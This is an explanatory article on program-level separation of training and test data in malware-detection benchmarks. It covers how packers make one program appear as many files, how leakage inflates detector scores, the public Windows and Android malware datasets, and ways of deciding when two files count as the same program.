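# Program-level separation of training and test data in malware-detection benchmarks

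## Malware detectors, packers and test sets

Program-level separation is a rule for splitting a collection of malicious and harmless programs into training and test data for a malware detector. It requires all versions and derivatives of a program, including copies compressed or encrypted by a packer, to stay on the same side of the split. The rule is needed because one program can exist as many different files. Suppose a dataset contains two copies of a program that steals passwords, one processed with UPX, a free packer that compresses executable files, and the other with Themida, a commercial packer that encrypts and disguises them. Both copies do the same thing when they run, but their contents on disk differ, and so do their SHA-256 hashes, which malware collections use to tell files apart. The dataset therefore lists them as two files, and a random split could put one in the training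 data and the other in the test data. The detector would then be tested on a program from its training data. Program-level separation still allows the same packer to appear on both sides. Keeping all of a packer's files out of training is a separate rule, which tests whether a detector can handle a packer that was not in its training data.

Packed copies of a program are easy to make in bulk. In *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020), Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues ran 50,724 Windows programs through nine existing packers and one of their own, which produced 341,444 packed files, nearly seven per program.

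### How a static detector scores a file

A learned detector is a statistical model fitted to files already labelled malicious or benign. A static detector classifies a file without running it, while a dynamic one runs the file on an isolated machine and records what it does. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues (2021) chose static features for *BODMAS* because they are fast. They note that running each file takes far more resources, and that current malware can detect the isolated machine and stay inactive.

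The usual input is a Portable Executable (PE) file, the format of Windows programs and libraries. It opens with headers, which record details such as the target machine, the linker version and the address where execution begins. Sections follow the headers, by convention .text for code and .data for data, and an import table lists the functions the program uses from Windows libraries. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) reduces each file to eight groups of features, or measurements that a model can use. Five groups come from reading the PE format and cover the headers, imports, exports, sections and general facts such as file size. The other three can be computed for any file. They are a count of how often each byte value occurs, a similar count that also records how disordered the surrounding bytes are, and statistics on readable strings, including how many look like web addresses or registry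 keys.

A hash function assigns each imported function to one of 1,024 slots. After similar treatment of the other groups, every file becomes a row of 2,351 numbers. A learning algorithm called gradient boosting uses the labelled rows to build 100 small decision trees, whose combined output is a score between 0 and 1. Files that score above a chosen threshold count as malware. At a threshold of 0.871, Anderson and Roth's model flagged fewer than 0.1% of the benign test files and caught about 93% of the malicious ones. At a lower threshold, it flagged just under 1% of the benign files and caught over 98% of the malicious ones.

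Detectors differ in the input they use. Aghakhani and colleagues included byte n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive bytes. With n set to six, they found over a billion distinct n-grams in 1,000 files and kept the 13,000 most informative. MalConv, a neural network, takes raw bytes as input and needs no hand-made features. When Anderson and Roth trained it on the EMBER files, it took ten days, while the trees took three hours and performed slightly better. More recently, in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) wrote out each file's headers, imports, strings and decompiled code as a plain description and had a language model answer typed questions about it with probabilities. This method also produces a score to which a threshold is applied.

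An Android app comes as an APK file, an archive of the app's code and resources. The procedure is the same, but without the Windows-specific features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a successor to EMBER, represents an APK with 696 numbers covering size, byte counts and string patterns, compared with 2,568 for a Windows file.

### Detection, family classification, packing detection

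Interpreting a score in this field requires knowing which task it measures. *Detection* decides whether a file is malicious or benign. *Family classification* assigns a malicious file to a malware family, which *MOTIF* (Joyce, Amlani and colleagues, 2021) defines as files that derive from a common source code. *Packing detection* decides whether a file is packed, whether or not it is malicious. Antivirus firms use it to choose which files to put through slow, resource-intensive unpacking, according to *Adversarially Robust Assembly Language Model for Packed Executables Detection* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2025). *Packer identification* determines which tool packed the file. Because research has focused almost entirely on detection and family classification, Joyce, Raff and colleagues (2023), in *MalDICT*, released data including 252,148 malicious files with tags for 79 packers.

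Some tasks are much harder than others. On EMBER2024, gradient-boosted trees caught 94.48% of the malware while flagging 1% of benign files, but the same kind of model identified the correct family for only 67.97% of the test files. Packer identification can be trivial or very hard. Aghakhani and colleagues trained a model that recognised each packer with precision and recall above 99.99%, on files that they had packed themselves. On EMBER2024, where the packer tags come from antivirus products' labels, precision averaged 21%.

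### What a packer hides and what it leaves

A packer turns a finished program into a new file that does the same job. It compresses or encrypts the program's code and resources, writes the result into the new file, and adds a small piece of restoring code, called the stub, where execution begins. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) describes what happens when a user starts the packed file. The system loads the stub into memory, and the stub decrypts or decompresses the original program and then transfers control to it.

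UPX's stub for Linux programs is only about 1,700 bytes long, and the command upx -d reverses the packing. On Windows, UPX creates a section named UPX1 for the packed data and an empty one named UPX0, which reserves room for the unpacked program. Other packers are much more elaborate. Aghakhani and colleagues use a scale of six types, from a single unpacking routine, as in UPX, to packers that unpack as little as one instruction of the original program at a time. Themida instead translates the code into instructions for its own virtual machine.

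Attackers pack malware because packing changes a file's signature, the pattern antivirus products use to recognise known malware. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists packing for this reason in its entry *Obfuscated Files or Information* (2020). A static detector loses more than the signature, because packing also hides the original instructions and most of the strings and imports. Li and colleagues make the stronger claim that only the unpacking routine and the packed data remain visible.

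Packed files often keep traces of the original program. Of the nine existing packers that Aghakhani and colleagues used, five always preserved the Rich header, a record of the compiler and object files used to build the program, and the other four preserved it in 20 to 30% of files. Most packers also leave the headers of embedded .CAB archives readable. These traces link packed copies of the same program.

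The stub also links all the files that one packer has produced, malicious or not. Di Gennaro, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) used this link to build a packer identifier in *PackHero*. They found that parts of the call graph, the map of which function calls which, stay identical or similar across files from the same packer. Entropy, a measure of disorder that runs from 0 to 8 bits per byte, can also reveal packing, because compressed and encrypted data look random. A common rule treats anything above 7.0 as packed, but the threshold varies between tools from 6.5 to 7.4, and Li and colleagues cite a finding that over 30% of malware samples use encoding tricks to stay under 7.0.

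Packing causes trouble for detectors mainly because legitimate software is packed too. UPX's manual says it reduces the disk space many programs take up by 30 to 50%, and software companies pack to protect their code and prevent licence abuse. Ordinary Android developers use online packing services, according to *Understanding Android Obfuscation Techniques* (2018). These services wrap the whole app and add recognisable files of their own. In the data that a security vendor gave Aghakhani and colleagues, 75% of malicious samples were packed and, in the worst quarter, 50% of benign ones. An earlier study of 3 million web downloads, which they cite, put the figures at 58% and 54%. The gap is wider in training datasets. *Beyond the Wrapper* (2026) reports that malware in them is packed much more often than benign software, so a model can score well by treating packing itself as a sign of malware.

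Antivirus products seem to treat packing as a sign of malware. Aghakhani and colleagues used Themida to pack 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 and uploaded them to VirusTotal, a service that scans files with about 70 antivirus products. Of these programs, 564 were each flagged by more than ten products. Many datasets take their labels from VirusTotal, so these errors can pass into the training data.

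### Training, validation and test sets

Researchers normally split a dataset into three parts. They fit the model on the training set, use the validation set for later choices, such as when to stop training and where to put the threshold, and use the test set only for the final measurement. Basciano and colleagues, for example, set their threshold to flag 1% of the benign validation files. On the test files, the same threshold flagged 1.45% of the benign files and caught 93.47% of the malware. The 1.45% is the more reliable estimate of the false-positive rate because nothing was tuned on the test files.

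A user of the detector wants to know its error rate on files that nobody has collected yet. If the test files are independent draws from the same source as those future files, the error rate on the test set is an unbiased estimate of that rate. For a true rate p and n test files, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1−p)/n). EMBER's test set has 100,000 benign files, so a detector with a true false alarm rate of 0.1% would flag about 100 of them, give or take 10. With 10,000 benign files it would flag about 10, give or take 3, which is hardly precise enough to rank two good detectors. In *SOREL-20M*, Harang and Rudd (2020) thought even EMBER too small for rates of 1 in 1,000 and below, and recommended evaluation sets of 3 to 4 million files.

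The formula assumes independence, which the most common way of splitting does not ensure. In a random split, the researcher shuffles the files and assigns, for example, 70% to training and 30% to testing. This makes the two parts similar in composition, but not independent when some files are copies of each other. Two packed copies of one program land on opposite sides 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). The measured score then tends to be too high because it partly reflects recognition of programs from the training set, a problem called train-test leakage. Copies that land together in the test set make the true uncertainty larger than the formula gives, because ten copies of one program count as ten results although they may carry little more information than one.

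### Measures of performance

In a test set of 1,000 files, 100 malicious and 900 benign, a detector might flag 80 of the malicious files and 9 of the benign ones.

| Measure | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (TPR), or recall | Share of malicious files flagged | 80/100 = 80% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of benign files flagged | 9/900 = 1% |
| Accuracy | Share of all files judged correctly | 971/1,000 = 97.1% |
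| Balanced accuracy | Average of the shares judged correctly in each class | (80% + 99%)/2 = 89.5% |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of recall and precision (the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 80/89) | 84.7% |
| AUROC | Chance that a random malicious file scores higher than a random benign one | Needs the scores themselves |

Suppose two malicious files score 0.9 and 0.4, and two benign files score 0.5 and 0.1. The malicious file scores higher in three of the four malicious-benign pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75.

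Accuracy overstates a detector's performance when one class dominates. A program that never flagged anything would have 90% accuracy on these 1,000 files, but a balanced accuracy of 50%. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that no antivirus firm would tolerate. Two of the detectors that Basciano and colleagues compared had nearly identical AUROCs, 0.9946 and 0.9943, but at an FPR of 0.1%, the first caught 59.15% of the malware and the second 46.59%.

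### The main public collections

The studies repeatedly use four public collections of Windows files. EMBER, from 2018, holds features for 1.1 million files, 300,000 of them unlabeled, and a second release added another million. SOREL-20M covers nearly 20 million files from January 2017 to April 2019. It also includes 9.9 million of the malware files, which Harang and Rudd disarmed by zeroing two header fields so that they cannot run. BODMAS has 57,293 malicious and 77,142 benign files, with family labels for 581 families and malware dates from August 2019 to September 2020. MOTIF has only 3,095 malicious files from 454 families, but its family labels come from security firms' published analyses. A majority vote of antivirus products matched those labels only 62.10% of the time. EMBER2024 adds 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024 in six formats, including Android's.

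EMBER, SOREL-20M and BODMAS identify files by SHA-256 hash, so the two copies of the password stealer would count as separate files in each. For copyright reasons, none of the three includes the benign programs themselves, so anyone looking for copies among the benign files must work from features and hashes or obtain the programs elsewhere.

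## How leakage raises a test score

Suppose a researcher goes through a test set and marks every file that has a copy or close relative in the training data. Call these files leaked and the rest clean. If the set has n files, m of them leaked, and the detector gets c leaked files and d clean files right, its accuracy is (c + d)/n. That is the same as

(m/n) × (c/m) + ((n − m)/n) × (d/(n − m)).

Here m/n is the leaked share, L, and the other two ratios, c/m and d/(n − m), are the accuracies on the leaked and the clean files. So

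measured accuracy = L × (accuracy on leaked files) + (1 − L) × (accuracy on clean files).

Accuracy on clean files estimates how well the detector will do on new programs. The measured accuracy exceeds it by L × (accuracy on leaked files − accuracy on clean files), where L is the fraction of test files that are leaked.

The same arithmetic works for the true positive rate if L is the leaked share of the malicious files, and for the false positive rate if L is the leaked share of the benign ones. The two shares can differ a lot. If a dataset has many repacked copies of the same malware but few copies among its benign programs, the measured true positive rate will be too high and the false positive rate about right. The arithmetic is less simple for F1, because removing the leaked files usually changes the proportion of malware in the test set, which changes F1. For this reason, Liu, Caragea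 and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Train-Test Leakage on Machine Learning-based Android Malware Detection*, added balanced accuracy when they compared detectors before and after removing leaked apps.

Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, derived a formula of the same form, but it uses the duplication rate of the whole dataset, which can be lower than L. In one collection of Java methods, 68.7% of the entries were surplus copies, and he expected a random 60/40 split to leave 77.8% of the test entries with a counterpart in training. The second figure is higher because a test file with many copies is leaked if even one of them lands in training. If a program has k copies and 70% of files go to training, a test copy is leaked with probability 1 − 0.3^(k−1). That is 70% for two copies, 91% for three and 99.9% for seven. Aghakhani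 and colleagues' collection had nearly seven packed files per program, so after a random split almost every test file would have a relative in training.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) varied L directly, though for a different task, finding vulnerable code. The researchers added increasing shares of the test data to the language models' fine-tuning data. With 20% of the test data leaked, F1 was about 0.08 to 0.11 higher, and the gain grew almost linearly with the share, much as the formula predicts.

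### When the worse detector wins

Consider two invented detectors and a test set with L = 0.36.

| | Leaked files (36%) | Clean files (64%) | Whole test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 99% | 68% | 79.2% |
| Model B | 88% | 73% | 78.4% |

Model A scores 0.8 points higher on the test, although Model B is five points better on programs that neither was trained on. The leaked share is realistic. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks*, Larson and Leach (2026) found that 36.2% of the test images in MalNet-Tiny had an exact or near copy in the training data. MalNet-Tiny is a benchmark for sorting Android programs, converted to images, into types such as adware.

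A model's gap is its accuracy on leaked files minus its accuracy on clean ones. A's measured lead over B equals its lead on clean files plus L, the leaked fraction of the test set, times A's gap minus B's gap. A trails B by 5 points on clean files, but A's gap is 31 points and B's is 15, so at L = 0.36 A's measured lead is −5 + 0.36 × 16, or about 0.8 points. A scores higher than B only when L exceeds 5/16, roughly 31%. Two benchmarks built from the same programs could therefore rank the two models in opposite orders if one contained more copies than the other.

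Liu and colleagues found such a reversal between two Android malware detectors, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a graph neural network. Leakage can also make one model appear better than another when it is not. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, re-examined papers in which complex models beat logistic regression at predicting civil wars. After they corrected the leakage, the complex models were no longer substantively better.

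### When leakage does no harm

If a detector is as accurate on clean files as on leaked ones, the measured score is right whatever the value of L. This can happen when the task is easy. In Malimg, a set of malware images sorted by family, about a third of the test images have a near copy in training, yet Larson and Leach measured a drop of less than a point, within the margin of error, when they retrained without the overlap. It can also happen when the model cannot detect that a test file is related to a training file, for example because two packers leave no common trace of a program in the features. Ranking two models correctly requires only that the gap between accuracy on leaked and clean files be the same for both.

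Leakage that has little effect on one measure can still inflate another. A detector with 99% accuracy on test files free of leakage can gain at most one point of accuracy from leakage. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, however, the same detector may miss a large part of the malware, so leakage could raise its detection rate by much more.

The score gap between leaked and clean files is also an imperfect measure of what leakage contributed, because leaked files may be easier for other reasons, such as belonging to a large and uniform malware family. Larson and Leach dealt with this by reweighting the accuracy on clean images to match the mix of families among the leaked ones. Ideally, one would compare the model's score on the leaked files with the score it would have had on them if their relatives had been missing from training. No single training run gives both scores, and removing the relatives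 and retraining also changes the training set.

### Memorising and generalising

A detector can classify a test file correctly by generalising or by memorising. It generalises when it uses a pattern that also holds for programs outside the training data. For example, the test file may read the browser's stored passwords and contact a remote server, and most training files that did both were malicious. It memorises when it uses the peculiarities of a particular training file, such as odd section sizes and a Rich header that the test file shares with one known password stealer. Both raise accuracy equally, but memorising doesn't help the detector classify a program that nobody has collected.

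Training adjusts a model to reduce its error on the training files, and memorising those files can reduce that error as much as generalising does. A small model cannot store a separate rule for each program, so it must find rules that cover many programs. A model with enough trees or weights can learn rules specific to individual programs. Once such a rule classifies a training file correctly, the error on that file is near zero, and further training on it does little to replace the rule with a broader one.

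Researchers usually guard against memorisation by stopping training when the validation score no longer improves. A random split defeats this safeguard because it also puts relatives of the training files in the validation set, so memorising the training files improves the validation score. It also makes the detection threshold too low. Benign validation files with copies in the training set tend to get unusually low scores, so a threshold that flags 1% of them will flag more than 1% of new benign files.

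Allamanis tested the effect of capacity on code completion, the task of predicting the next piece of a program as someone types it. He trained one neural network at several sizes and compared its accuracy on test files with and without copies in the training data. The difference widened as the network grew, and he concluded that a comparison on duplicated data is unfair to smaller models. The type of model also matters. Larson and Leach also tried a nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps every training image and gives a test image the label of the most similar one. When they removed the copies from the benchmarks with harmful leakage, this classifier lost more accuracy than the deep networks did. Allamanis recommends running such a classifier as a check, because a surprisingly good score from pure lookup suggests that the test set contains copies.

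### Four channels

Information about the test files can reach a model through exact copies, near-copies, a trait that a group of files shares, or training data newer than the test files.

A test file can give the model the same input as a training file even if the two files differ. Larson and Leach describe two Android apps that differ only in a signing certificate and a version string. The apps have different SHA-256 hashes but identical bytecode, so a model that takes only the bytecode gets the same input for both.

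Near-copies differ in a few details, as when a developer rebuilds a program with small fixes or an attacker changes a server address. The model will usually give them almost the same score. They can raise the test score as much as exact copies do. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) studies the detection of passwords and other secrets left in source code. Removing exact duplicates lowered a random forest's test score from 0.89 to 0.77, and removing similar samples as well lowered it to 0.65.

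Otherwise unrelated files may also share one trait, such as a packer's stub or a library that a developer includes in all their apps. If every training file with the trait has the same label, the model can apply that label to any test file that has it, even if the training data didn't include that program. Two copies of one program from different packers can leak in much the same way if both keep its Rich header. A shared trait can also lower a score. If only malware used a certain packer in the training data, the model is likely to flag a benign test program with the same stub as malware.

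Training on files newer than the test files can raise the score even when the training set contains no relatives of the test files. A detector trained on files from 2024 and tested on files from 2023 may benefit from learning techniques that attackers had barely begun to use in 2023. No detector in service could have had that advantage, so Liu and colleagues always regard this kind of leakage as a flaw in the experiment, whereas apps resembling older ones do turn up in real use. Splitting the data by date removes this leakage but still leaves copies of the same program in both the training and test sets.

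The mixture formula suits exact copies and near-copies best because, once the researcher sets how similar a near-copy must be, each test file either has such a copy in the training data or does not. A library shared by training and test files may help the detector only a little, which makes it harder to separate leaked files from clean ones. Training data from after the test period may help on any test file, which may leave no clean files for comparison.

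### Shortcuts

A score can also be too high even when the training set contains no relatives of the test programs and no files newer than them. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of all the apps come from Google Play, but about 70% of those that at least ten antivirus products flag come from Chinese app markets. A researcher who ignores the sources is therefore likely to collect benign apps mostly from one place and malware mostly from another.

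Arp and colleagues built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play, then added 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets to one and 1,000 from Google Play to the other. A linear classifier using features from an earlier detector, DREBIN, such as requested permissions and network addresses, caught 96.4% of the malware in the mixed-source dataset but 84.6% in the Google Play dataset. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of the five strongest signs of a benign app was the address play.google.com, so the classifier had partly learned to tell where an app came from.

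Separating the mixed-source dataset by program would not help, because the benign apps on both sides would still come from Google Play and the malicious ones from Chinese markets. In the formula, copies raise the accuracy on leaked files, while a shortcut also raises the accuracy on clean files, so its effect remains after the researcher removes every leaked file. The researcher can fix the problem by taking both classes from the same source or by testing on files from elsewhere.

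Packing can produce either problem. If a dataset contains a packer's stub only in malware, the researcher can put all of that packer's files on one side of the split, and the stub no longer helps on the test. But if malware is packed more often than benign software across all packers, high entropy will separate the classes under any split. Whether this is a fault depends on the task, since high entropy is a legitimate clue for packing detection.

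### How researchers have classified leakage

The experiment on app markets was part of a broader review of machine learning in computer security, which Arp and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2022. They listed ten pitfalls: sampling bias, inaccurate labels, data snooping, spurious correlations, tuning parameters on the test set, poor baselines, unsuitable performance measures, ignoring how rare attacks are, evaluation only in the laboratory, and an inappropriate threat model. Reviewers checked 30 papers from the four leading security conferences and found at least three of the pitfalls in every one. Sampling bias was at least partly present in 90% of the papers and data snooping in 73%. The papers discussed only 22% of the problems the reviewers found.

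Data snooping means training with information that would not be available in practice. Arp and colleagues divide it into test snooping (such as choosing features with the test set included), temporal snooping (ignoring dates), and selective snooping (such as removing outliers based on statistics of the complete dataset). The eight kinds they list do not include copies of the same program, as Liu and colleagues pointed out.

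Kapoor and Narayanan collected 22 papers that reported errors affecting a total of 294 studies in 17 scientific fields. They sorted the leakage into eight types, and their list includes duplicates. The malware-detection examples below are illustrations.

| Type | Example in malware detection |
|---|---|
| No test set | Reporting accuracy on the training files |
| Preprocessing on training and test data | Scaling features by averages over all files |
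| Feature selection on training and test data | Picking the most informative n-grams with the test files included |
| Duplicates | The same program in training and test |
| Illegitimate features | Using the number of antivirus detections when the labels come from it |
| Temporal leakage | Training on malware from 2024 and testing on malware from 2023 |
| Non-independence | Two versions of a program on opposite sides |
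| Sampling bias in the test set | Leaving out files on which antivirus products disagree |

Program-level separation addresses duplicates and non-independence between related programs. Kapoor and Narayanan do not count non-independence as leakage when the scientific claim concerns data related to the training set in the same way as the test data are.

Apicella, Isgrò and Prevete (2024), in *Don't Push the Button!*, object to counting sampling bias in the test set as leakage, because a biased test need not pass any information to the model. They sort leakage by whether it arises in collecting the data, in preprocessing or in the split. Split-related leakage has two forms. In similarity leakage, which covers copies, the same or overlapping data appear in both the training and test sets. In distribution leakage, which covers group traits and knowledge of the future, the split ignores where or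 when the data arose. In their example, a set of about 1,200 brain scans from 340 patients, splitting by patient instead of by scan lowered the accuracy of an Alzheimer's disease classifier by about 8%. They reserve the term data-collecting leakage for contamination that no better split can remove, which includes the app-market shortcut. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) instead sorts leakage by the statistical mechanism that determines the size of its effect, which can be estimation, selection or memorisation. Program copies belong under memorisation.

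Evertz and colleagues did an audit similar to that of Arp and colleagues, covering 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security. Every paper had at least one of nine pitfalls, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases. More than a fifth of the papers had data leakage, which can happen in an additional way with language models. The internet text and code used in a model's original training may include the test data, and many developers do not disclose what they trained on. When a test set had been public before a model's training cutoff, the reviewers could often mark leakage only as likely. The same uncertainty applies to malware detectors built on language models, such as the one Basciano and colleagues tested, because separating a dataset by program does not control what the model was originally trained on.

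## When two files count as the same program

A researcher can compute the leaked share L only after deciding which test files count as copies or relatives of training files. Matching by file hash and matching by family name identify very different sets of test files, and several other definitions fall in between. The table lists the definitions from narrowest to widest.

| What the two files share | Test | Where the test fails |
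|---|---|---|
| The whole file | Compare SHA-256 hashes | One changed byte gives a new hash |
| The model's input | Hash the pixels, feature vector or text that the model receives | The answer changes with the model |
| The code (one code species) | Hash the executable sections, or the disassembled or decompiled code | One changed instruction separates two versions |
| Most of their bytes | Compare similarity hashes, such as TLSH, against a threshold | Packing hides relatives, and a common installer joins strangers |
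| The product, in different versions | Compare publisher and package records, or match functions one by one | Malware rarely has release records |
| The program inside a packed or repackaged copy | Unpack both and compare | Many packers have no public unpacker |
| An ancestor (forks and other derivatives) | No agreed test | Nobody has settled how much common code is enough |
| The malware family | Compare family names | Names are unreliable, and benign programs have none |
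| A library | Match known library functions | Joins a large part of all software |

The order is only rough because each row concerns a different property. A utility packed with Themida shares few bytes with the original, although it is the same program. Two unrelated products built with the same installer can share most of their bytes.

### The same file and the same input

Two files with the same hash are identical, but files of the same program can have different hashes. Haq and Caballero (2019) explain in *A Survey of Binary Code Similarity* that compiling the same source twice with the same settings can produce two hashes, because the compiler writes the date into the header. Signing a program also changes its hash, but not its authentihash, which leaves out the signature. In *Family Ties* (2025), Vitale, van Liebergen and colleagues grouped 79,993 labelled malware files by authentihash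 and found only seven groups with more than one family name. In all seven the labels were at fault, because some names were aliases for one family and three files had the wrong name.

A detector may receive only part of a file or a summary of it. The two Android apps with identical bytecode would give a bytecode model the same input, but their EMBER2024 features would differ slightly because those features cover the whole APK. In either case, the apps count as one program for program-level separation and belong in the same group.

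Larson and Leach represented the same MOTIF malware files as images and as EMBER feature vectors. They found that 19.7% of the images were near-duplicates, compared with 2.2% of the feature vectors, because common headers, stubs and padding give images almost the same texture. The rate also depends on the type of image. In MaleX, a collection of about a million Windows programs, 13.3% of the images had a pixel-identical copy when each pixel stood for a byte, compared with 6.4% when the image recorded how often pairs of bytes occur. A split that has no copies for one model can therefore still leak for a model that uses a different input.

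Two files can produce identical inputs even if they contain different programs. The images in Virus-MNIST, for example, show only the first kilobyte of each file, and unrelated programs can begin with the same header. If one such file is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the difference between the programs hardly matters for the test score, because the model is still tested on an input it was trained on.

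### The same code

In *Beyond Raw Bytes* (2026), Kurlandski, Berger and colleagues compared Windows programs by their code alone. They extracted each file's executable sections, used the tool Ghidra to translate them into instructions (disassembly) and an approximation of C source (decompilation), and hashed all three. Files with identical code form a code species. Extracting the sections takes about a millisecond per file, while decompiling takes 14 seconds on average.

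This comparison ignores icons, signatures and compilation dates, but it treats two files as different programs if a single instruction differs. Decompiled text is also sensitive to small changes. Ghidra names an unknown function after its address, so inserting code near the start of a program can change the names of the functions that follow it.

Different programs can also be mistaken for the same one when their executable code is only a wrapper. A self-extracting archive made with 7-Zip can consist of a standard program, 7zS.sfx, followed by a compressed payload. Vitale and colleagues found this program with different payloads in malware from 12 families. All of these files have the same executable code, and so does any harmless product distributed in the same wrapper. A researcher who keeps one file for each distinct set of executable code would discard all but one of them. To find out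 whether two products in the same wrapper are the same program, the researcher has to extract and compare their payloads.

Packers can cause the same error if they store the encrypted program outside the executable sections, because only the unpacking stub is then compared. Kurlandski and colleagues removed packed files beforehand, partly because Ghidra could produce malformed output from them without warning. Basciano and colleagues hashed the executable sections, but put installers, AutoIt scripts and .NET programs in a separate part of the evaluation.

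Files with identical code can also have opposite labels. Larson and Leach found 17,317 MaleX images in groups of identical images that contained both malware and benign programs. One label may be wrong, or the files may differ in a part that the comparison leaves out. For instance, a remote-control tool could be harmless with one server address in its data section and malicious with another. Kurlandski and colleagues discard both files when a malicious and a benign program have identical decompiled code, because the true label is then ambiguous. They keep one file with the most common family name if the files in a species differ only in their malware family labels.

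Discarding both files when their labels conflict removes unreliable labels, but it can also remove hard cases that a detector will meet in use. The alternative is to keep both files in one group. Splitting them between training and test data would probably lower the score, because a model that learned the malicious copy would tend to flag the benign one.

### Similar bytes

A similarity hash, also called a fuzzy hash, gives similar values for similar files. Oliver, Cheng and Chen introduced one of the best known in *TLSH* (2013). Their method slides a five-byte window along the file, assigns combinations of three bytes from each window to 128 buckets, and counts the entries in each bucket. The hash uses two bits per bucket to record which quartile the count falls in. The distance between two files is the sum of the differences between their buckets and between properties such as file length.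 A distance of 0 means the files are identical or very similar.

The user has to choose a TLSH distance threshold. On MOTIF, Larson and Leach found a median distance of 1 between files whose images had the same fingerprint, 280 between other pairs from the same family, and 390 between pairs from different families. A threshold of 30 therefore catches copies and close variants but misses most of a family. *BCD* (2021) reports that false positives increase significantly beyond a distance of 100.

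For EMBER2024, Joyce and colleagues discarded any file within a TLSH distance of 30 of one already chosen from the same week. They cite a false positive rate of 0.00181% at this threshold. A week's 50,500 files form about 1.3 billion pairs, so at that rate some 23,000 pairs of unrelated files would match. These false matches do little harm in EMBER2024, where another file replaced each discarded one. They would do more harm if a researcher put the two files of every matching pair in the same group.

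The check in EMBER2024 compares files only within the same week, which makes each week's data more varied. It removes no near-duplicates between the training and test sets, because the training files come from the first 52 weeks and the test files from the last 12.

Chains of similar files cause a further difficulty. With an ordinary distance, if A is within 30 of B and B is within 30 of C, then A and C are at most 60 apart. *Trie Correcting TLSH scalability claims for large dataset malware forensics* (2025) points out that TLSH distances violate this rule, the triangle inequality. One reason is that a bucket adds 1 to the distance between two files if it differs by one quarter and 2 if it differs by two, but 6 if it differs by three. If a bucket is in the lowest quarter for A, the second for B and the highest for C, it adds 1 to the distance from A to B and 2 to the distance from B to C,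 but 6 to the distance from A to C.

Small changes to a program can affect its similarity hash unevenly. Pagani, Dell'Amico and Balzarotti (2018), in *Beyond Precision and Recall*, inserted instructions that do nothing into an SSH client and found that in some cases two were enough to reduce the similarity score to zero. The extra instructions moved later functions and sections, which changed references throughout the file.

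They also tested something close to a new malware strain built from leaked source code. They modified two malicious programs, Mirai for Linux and Grum for Windows, by changing the server address, adding tricks to evade analysis, or adding a function that collects the names of the computer's users. On a scale where 100 is the highest similarity, TLSH gave the modified builds scores between 84 and 99. The older hash ssdeep gave 0 in every case.

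A real strain may differ much more, especially if its makers use another compiler or pack the binary. It is still derived from the leaked program, so program-level separation would keep both in the training set or both in the test set, even if TLSH failed to match them.

### Versions, packed copies and libraries

Two builds of Windows contain different versions of kernel32.dll, a library that programs use to call basic system functions. Their file hashes differ, and so do their code hashes if Microsoft has changed even one function. Haq and Caballero describe tools that match the functions of an old version to those of a new one and list which are new, missing or modified. This is slow for millions of files, so most datasets with benign software need a faster method. Basciano and colleagues recorded where each benign file came from and split the files by software component, which keeps the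 versions of a program together without comparing code.

It is harder to tell from the files alone that a utility and its packed copy are the same program. If the packer is UPX, a researcher can unpack the copy and compare the two directly, but many malware authors use custom packers that have no ready-made unpacker. One proposed shortcut is to compare import hashes, which cover only the table of imported functions, on the theory that a packed copy still needs the same functions as the original. But packers often replace that table with a short one of their own. In Vitale and colleagues' data, one group of files with the same import hash consisted of Themida-packed malware with only two imports.

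The safest evidence that two files contain the same program is a record of what went into the packer. Aghakhani and colleagues had such a record because they packed the programs themselves, but a collection of malware found in use does not come with one.

A similar problem arises when someone repackages a popular Android app by adding malicious code and signing it again. Most of the code is unchanged, so the copy is a derivative of the original, although the original is benign and the copy is malware. If one is in the training set and the other is in the test set, the model may recognise the original and miss the malicious addition.

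Two unrelated programs can also contain the same large library. A similarity test may then wrongly match them, depending on how much of each file the library fills. Pagani and colleagues built five Linux libraries into a C program and searched for them with four similarity hashes. TLSH matched 0.4% of the library files, and the best of the four matched 12.8%. These rates were low partly because a 13-kilobyte library file is much smaller than a one-megabyte program.

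The result reverses when the common part is most of the file. A program written in the scripting language AutoIt usually contains the language's whole interpreter and a relatively small script by the program's author. In Vitale and colleagues' data, ssdeep put 173 AutoIt files from 19 families into one cluster.

### The case for a narrow line and for a wide one

A narrow definition, such as identical code, is easy to reproduce and leaves most of the data available. But it also leaves many related files on opposite sides of the split, since recompiling a program or changing one function is enough to make it count as a different program. Similarity hashes match more of these variants but still miss many. When Vitale and colleagues clustered their files with TLSH, 33,412 of the 79,993 matched no other file, even though most of the families had 100 members. Some of those files may be unlike the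 rest of their family, but others are probably packed or rebuilt variants that the hash failed to match.

A wide definition would group those variants together, but it would also include many unrelated programs. Vitale and colleagues estimate that packers, installers and similar tools caused up to 45% of the TLSH clusters that mixed families. Links also chain together, so if one installer links five families and a library links one of those to ten others, all of them end up in a single group. A group cannot be split between training and test sets, so if one holds half the dataset's malware, the researcher must either accept lopsided sets or put the whole group in training and test on what is left.

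Which error matters more depends on the purpose. Vitale and colleagues put precision first because clusters that mix families often lead to wrong conclusions. Researchers splitting data into training and test sets can tolerate more false links, because putting two unrelated programs on the same side does no direct harm, while putting copies of one program on opposite sides inflates the score. This favours a fairly broad definition of "the same program", up to the point where false links begin to affect what ends up in the test set. For example, if every file from one installer goes into the test set, both the installer and the programs are absent from training, and either could cause a low score.

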